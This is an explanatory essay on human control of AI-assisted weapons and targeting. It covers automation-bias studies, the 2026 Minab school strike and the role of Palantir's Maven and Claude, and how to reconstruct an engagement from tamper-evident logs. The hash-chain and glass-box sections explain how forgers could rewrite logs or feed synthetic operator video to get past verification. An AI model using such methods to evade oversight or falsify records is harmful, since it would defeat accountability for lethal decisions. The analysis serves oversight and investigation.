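The cadets did respond to a description of the adviser's quality, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when told it had undergone "extensive testing and training" and 4.6% of the time when told it was still being tested. But the correctness of the advice was random, so the description gave no information about how often the adviser was right. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but the cadets were responding to a label that a supplier could also put on a poor classifier.

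### The September 2026 hearing on AI targeting

Software that recommends targets to people creates a problem similar to that of the gun, but at a larger scale. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission discussed the subject at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) in Washington on September 16, 2026. Witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none came from the Defense Department.

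One of the witnesses worked for Human Rights Watch, which called in a June briefing for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until rules are in place (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

The military had already responded to this concern earlier in the year, when Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said in a video about the war with Iran that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav. That assurance is about who decides, but the witnesses were concerned about how well that person can check. The US government has recognised the difference. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US statement to the UN talks that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment".

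The pace is now much faster. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in a US Army corps, using the Maven targeting software, matched the performance of a cell that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the reduction in staff may be harmless. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a video reported by ABC 17 News that the work used to be spread over eight or nine systems. People's judgment doesn't suffer when they stop copying data between systems.

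Whether the remaining people have time to check depends partly on how many targets they are given. Suppose a cell of 20 people, each working 12 hours a day, has to check 1,000 targets a day. If they do nothing else, they have about 14 minutes for each. That may be enough to compare two recent images, but not to find out who has been using a building for the past month. An armed force could test the cell as testers would test the gun, by inserting known wrong targets in an exercise and counting how many the cell catches at different speeds. The results would be a better reply to the witnesses than a promise that a person makes the final decision.

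Members of both parties introduced a bill in July that would require humans to make decisions on lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). It would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. The second requirement is more useful because it gives commanders something to compare the AI's recommendation with.

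### What training and screen design can repair

Training can correct false beliefs about a system, such as beliefs about what happens when a crew makes the launchers ready. It works better if people experience the system's failures themselves. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, engineering students who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail. The gun's operators should therefore practise with examples of the gulls it misclassified, and train again after each update, because the new model may make different mistakes.

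However, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. The problem can also grow as the system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors from automation bias with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

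A more accurate gun is safer overall, even though its operators catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If operators missed gulls at the rates in Wolfe's experiment, they would miss 16% of the errors made by a gun that was wrong in 100 of 1,000 selections, and the gun would fire at 16 wrong objects. They would miss 30% of the errors made by a gun that was wrong in only 10, but that gun would fire at 3. Because the detection rate changes with the gun's accuracy, the assurance case for a new model can't reuse the rate that operators achieved with the old one.

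Changing the screen design can make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made some participants decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, or wait for the suggestion to appear. These measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The gun's screen could show the image alone and reveal the system's label only after the operator had pressed "drone" or "other". The gun would hold fire if the two labels differed. This would suit a gun that waits for confirmation, but a four-second veto window leaves hardly any time for it.

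Puscas warns that adding dashboards to explain an AI system makes the system more complicated to operate and can compromise human control.

Training and a better screen don't help when the operator lacks the evidence to check the system's advice. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiments, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so even a perfectly trained participant sometimes couldn't check the advice. The gun's operator has the same problem if the image is too blurred to show whether the object is a gull, or if the base's drones look just like the enemy's. The operator then needs a better camera or a separate source of information, such as a list of the base's own flights.

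Operators also can't correct a commander's decision to accept more errors. Accounts differ on whether this happened with Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets in Gaza. Just Security cites reports that operators often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Training might have helped if operators were deferring to the system, but if commanders had knowingly accepted a certain error rate, a well-trained operator who followed the rules would have approved the same targets.

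If the gun's operators still fail the test after training and a redesign of the screen, the buyer should stop counting them as a safeguard. The claim that they stop any remaining errors would then have to come out of the assurance case, and the classifier and automatic limits would have to be good enough without relying on the operators.

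## Reconstruct an engagement and show that the record is intact

Trials measure how often operators miss a wrong target selection, but they can't show what happened in a particular engagement. After a weapon fires at the wrong target, investigators have logs, film and several people who may remember the event differently, some of whom may have a reason to alter the logs. Investigators therefore have to reconstruct the engagement and show that nobody has changed the record since.

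Suppose the gun shoots down one of the base's own survey drones, and the operator remembers pressing the stop control in time. All figures below for the gun are invented.

### The steps after a wrong shot

The gun's recorder keeps only the last ten minutes of video, so someone has to save it within minutes, and before switching the gun off. Investigators then copy the logs from the gun and the console, calculate a hash of each copy and lock the originals away. They also keep the model file and settings, and stop the supplier from sending updates. They interview everyone separately before showing anyone a replay, because people may adjust their memories to fit it.

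Next they align the clocks. The gun's log shows a selection at 6.00 seconds and a shot at 10.00. The console's log shows the operator pressing stop at 9.80, so the gun appears to have ignored a command. But the two devices also exchanged status messages, and these reveal the difference between their clocks. The console sent one at $t_1 = 2.000$ by its own clock, the gun received it at $t_2 = 2.350$ by the gun's clock and replied at $t_3 = 2.360$, and the console received the reply at $t_4 = 2.110$. The gun's clock was ahead by

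$$\frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2} = \frac{0.350 + 0.250}{2} = 0.300$$

seconds. The messages spent 0.100 seconds travelling in total, so this estimate can be wrong by at most 0.050 seconds, even if one direction was much slower than the other. On the gun's clock, the operator pressed stop at about 10.10, just after the shot.

The investigators can now set out what the gun and the operator each knew.

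| Gun's clock | What the gun had | What the operator had | What was really there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 s | Object 7, drone score 0.97, selected | No image yet | The base's survey drone, flying home |
| 8.6 s | The same entry, 1.4 s left | First image, labelled "drone" | The same drone |
| 10.0 s | Fires | The same image | The shot hits the drone |
| 10.1 s | Shot already logged | Presses stop | The drone is falling |

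The last column has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on the gun, such as the survey drone's flight log, its wreckage and the airfield's radar.

The operator was wrong about the timing but reacted quickly, 1.5 seconds after the image appeared. The image arrived 2.6 seconds after the selection, instead of the usual 0.8. With the usual delay, the same reaction would have stopped the shot with more than a second to spare. A field for friendly drones in the gun's world model would also have prevented the shot, and so would a rule that grounded the base's drones while the gun was on. The investigators should report all three causes, but they can't determine from the log alone who is to blame.

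### The Vincennes and its crew

After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on July 3, 1988, the crew gave investigators an account that the ship's tapes contradicted. During the engagement, crew members reported that an approaching aircraft was descending towards the ship, gaining speed and transmitting a military identification code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The captain ordered two missiles fired at it. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the recorded data that the aircraft had climbed steadily from take-off inside a commercial air corridor and had transmitted a civilian code.

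The combat system had measured the altitude and the code correctly, but those readings alone did not identify an airliner, and the crew had to interpret them. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a smaller screen and work out for themselves whether it was rising or falling.

According to the investigation, the military code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport, because an operator had probably left the identification equipment set to the airport's range. The investigation attributed the reports of a descent mainly to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. Later analysts suggested that the reports came from a mix-up over track numbers. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant US aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked for the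 old number would have received that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

These explanations require different repairs, and investigators can't tell from the aircraft's recorded altitude which one is correct. They would need to know which track number each operator requested and what the screen showed in response.

### The Patriot's disputed record in 1991

In the Gulf War, the missing evidence was about the targets. President George H. W. Bush said in February 1991 that Patriot missiles had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged. By April 1992, the US Army claimed success in more than 70% of engagements in Saudi Arabia and more than 40% in Israel. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from television footage that the true rate could be close to zero.

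GAO reviewed the evidence in a September 1992 report, *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*, and found the strongest kind, such as radar data showing Scud debris after a Patriot exploded, for only about 9% of engagements. In most of the others, nobody could tell whether the Patriot had succeeded, so the 9% is not a success rate.

It was hard to tell whether Patriots had destroyed Scud warheads, partly because US units had few recordings from the Patriot itself. More recordings would not have been enough, because the system could log a "probable kill" when a Patriot exploded too far from a Scud to destroy its warhead. The high-speed cameras and other instruments used on test ranges would have settled the question, but the Army did not have them in place during the war. Television footage was a poor substitute because a Scud flew at roughly 2,000 metres a second,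 so it moved about 67 metres between frames at 30 frames a second.

The gun's log has the same weakness. An entry that reads "target destroyed" may mean only that the object disappeared from the camera's view, so the base should send someone to look for the wreckage the same day.

### Hash chains

Once investigators have a log, they need to know whether anyone has edited it. A hash chain ties each entry to the one before. The recorder joins the previous hash $h_{i-1}$ to the new entry $e_i$ and calculates a new hash from the result:

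$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and the two bars mean "joined end to end". Three entries for the survey drone might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|
| 6.00 s: object 7 selected, drone score 0.97 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 10.00 s: gun fires | 7c1e | b240 |
| 10.15 s: stop command arrives | b240 | 09fa |

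Suppose someone wants to blame the gun and changes the time of the shot to 10.30. The second entry then hashes to 51d7 instead of b240. The third entry's hash no longer matches, because the recorder calculated it from b240. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see that it breaks at the second entry.

A careful forger would also recalculate the later hashes, making the chain consistent again. The forger could also delete the third entry and leave a valid chain of two. The protection therefore depends on a copy of the latest hash that the forger can't reach. If the gun sends its latest hash every few seconds to a computer that neither the base nor the supplier controls, the forged chain will end in a different value from the 09fa stored there. A forger can still change anything the recorder has written since the last message.

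A hash of four hexadecimal characters has only 65,536 possible values, so a forger could keep making small changes to a false entry until its hash matched the original entry's. Real hashes are longer to prevent this. A common type has 256 bits, which gives about $10^{77}$ possible values and makes that search hopeless unless someone finds a weakness in the hash function.

With an outside copy of the hash, the chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder sent it, but not that the entries were true. If the classifier gives a gull a score of 0.97, or the gun's clock is wrong, the chain preserves the error. Someone who tampers with the recorder's software beforehand can also produce false entries with valid hashes.

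The chain also does not prove that the log is complete. Numbering the entries and writing at least one every second would show if someone had switched the recorder off for a minute, but these measures would not reveal a drone that the classifier never detected.

### The glass box

Sealed records could also help states check one another. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a scheme for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. The two kinds can have identical hardware. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains that armed forces would see inspection of the weapons' software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, they could upload a different version after the inspectors left. The scheme therefore checks each attack afterwards.

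The operator's console would record the video and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record, and a sealed device would store only its hash and the time of the command to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". They call the device a glass box because its design would be public. A second glass box on the weapon would record the time of firing and receive the console's identifier over the radio link. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the identifiers on regular visits.

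If someone later questioned an attack, the organisation could ask for the full record and check it against the stored hash. The console's time stamp would have to be earlier than the weapon's. Altmann expects this check to come months after the attack, probably not much more than a year, so that the record no longer matters to the fighting. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or follow up suspicious ones, such as those with reactions too fast for a person.

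The example gun would not fit this scheme well, because the record of a normal shot contains no human command to verify. Gubrud and Altmann would allow exceptions for some defensive weapons under human supervision, but only where people react too slowly. A gun that waited for human confirmation before firing could comply without an exception.

Altmann argues that the scheme needs little new technology, because armed forces already record remote attacks and the hashing software is widely used. That seems right, but cheating is a bigger problem. The glass box seals whatever the console sends it, so a state could feed it a synthetic video of an operator while a computer chose the target. Faking the video live would have been hard in 2013 and is easier now. Altmann concedes that nobody has yet systematically studied cheating and the defences against it.

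A state could also use weapons that it never registered. A missing identifier is evidence only if inspectors know that an attack took place and which weapon carried it out. Even an accurate record may show that an operator approved a target after half a second. The scheme would prove that a person gave the command, but the treaty would need its own standard for how much that person had to know.

The scheme also needs more work on secrecy. Gubrud and Altmann say that a stolen database of identifiers would reveal only "strings of gibberish", but each identifier includes a time, so a thief would learn when and how often the weapons had fired. Gubrud and Altmann also want states to be able to reveal selected details. If the whole record has a single hash, removing even one frame means the record no longer matches it. The console would have to hash each part separately and then hash the list of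 hashes. A state could then release the operator's command and withhold the sensor video, and inspectors could still check the command.

Political will may be the hardest part. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and that independent verification has declined for about thirty years. Altmann suggests starting without a treaty, by having a trusted intermediary hold the hashes for willing states.

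### When the weapon destroys its recorder

A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its recorder. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station store the data and calculate the hashes. He says the rules for such weapons still need working out.

The radio link limits what the drone can send. If the drone used the gun's image format, twenty seconds of small images and scores would come to about 7.4 megabytes, which would take about a minute to send at one megabit a second. Sending every score but only one image a second would reduce this to less than 0.3 megabytes, which would take little more than two seconds, so the drone could send this data continuously. Sending only a hash would be useless, because the explosion would destroy the record needed for comparison.

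None of this works if an enemy jams the link. Jamming is also when autonomy is most attractive. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that autonomous weapons can in theory keep operating without a signal. Under the proposed treaty, a remotely controlled weapon without a link could not legally attack. A state outside such a treaty has worse options. It could fit a recorder that survives the explosion, though someone would have to recover it from enemy territory, or it could send a second drone to film the attack and carry the data home. Otherwise, it should accept that it may never be able to explain some attacks, and restrict the weapon's targets and area accordingly.

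### Secrecy and disclosure

An enemy could use a detailed record to get a drone past the gun, for example if it shows that blurred gulls score above 0.90 and dark drones against trees score 0.40. Some defence researchers argue that militaries should avoid producing explanations of a weapon's model at all, because a leak would help an enemy deceive the model.

Withholding explanations leaves the weakness in place, although the worry about leaks is reasonable. An enemy can discover the weakness by flying cheap drones past the gun and watching which ones it shoots, while the base's own testers may be slower to find it without explanations. Secrecy also gives little protection to a weapon adapted from a public model. Feldman and colleagues warn that an opponent can download the original model and search for inputs that fool it, and that adapting a model changes only a small part of the network,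 so the same inputs would probably still work.

The risk of publishing the gun's log depends mostly on how much of it is published. Twenty seconds of the log contain 600 images of one object with their scores, which would tell an enemy something about how the classifier scores that kind of object. A year's log would contain enough data for the enemy to train a copy of the classifier and practise against it. Investigators can work with the full log in a secure room and publish only the timeline, the causes and the log's hash. A court or a later inquiry can use the hash to confirm that it has received the same log. Waiting to publish until the supplier has replaced the model reduces the risk further, though a new model trained on the same photographs may have the same weakness.

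### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts are higher, including a figure of 182 from Iranian state media.

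The school building once belonged to a neighbouring military base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated the two between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had painted play areas. People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as a military target.

Press accounts agree that the data were out of date but differ on why nobody corrected them. In a letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, cited reports that an analyst had raised doubts about the site as early as 2019, and asked why officials kept revalidating it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found the analyst's note had been lost among systems that did not exchange data. According to CNN's sources,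 cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), officials instead ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the targeting software displayed alerts.

The main dispute is over Maven, Palantir's targeting software. People approve Maven's recommendations, so it is not an autonomous weapon. EconoTimes summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the Pentagon's review said that Maven had recommended the school as a target for the first day, and that some staff had trusted the software too much. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and reports that the military would have selected a fixed site like this in advance. The accounts could both be true, because people may have put the school on a list years earlier and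 Maven may then have moved it into the first day's attacks.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In March, US Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April. An official told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and needed further study. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. By November 26, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not published its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

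The following records would go a long way towards settling what AI did.

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Was the school already a first-day target before Maven processed it? | Dated copies of the target lists and every change to the site's entry |
| What did Maven add? | Its inputs, ranking and output for this site, with the version of each model |
| Who saw the analyst's note? | Transfers between the databases and a list of who opened the note |
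| Who dismissed the alerts? | Each alert, with the user, the time and the response |
| How closely did anyone check? | What the approvers' screens showed, and for how long |

If the school had the same priority on a list from before Maven's involvement, the software did not choose it. The software might still have played a part, because Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and people might otherwise have spent some of that time checking the targets. How often an alert appeared also matters. If 900 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried the same warning about old intelligence (the 900 is invented), dismissing it would have been routine, and the alert's design would be partly to blame, along with the people who ignored it.

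"AI" also refers to several functions here. Maven combined sensor data, matched targets to the units best placed to strike them and drafted plans of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder reports that Maven contained Anthropic's language model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

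The records of Claude's part may be the easiest to lose. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the replacement had been made. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so rerunning even the original version would not recover what it produced on February 28. Investigators need the saved prompts and outputs from that day. If nobody kept them, the old target lists could still show whether people had chosen the school beforehand, but not whether Claude had any part in moving it up the list.
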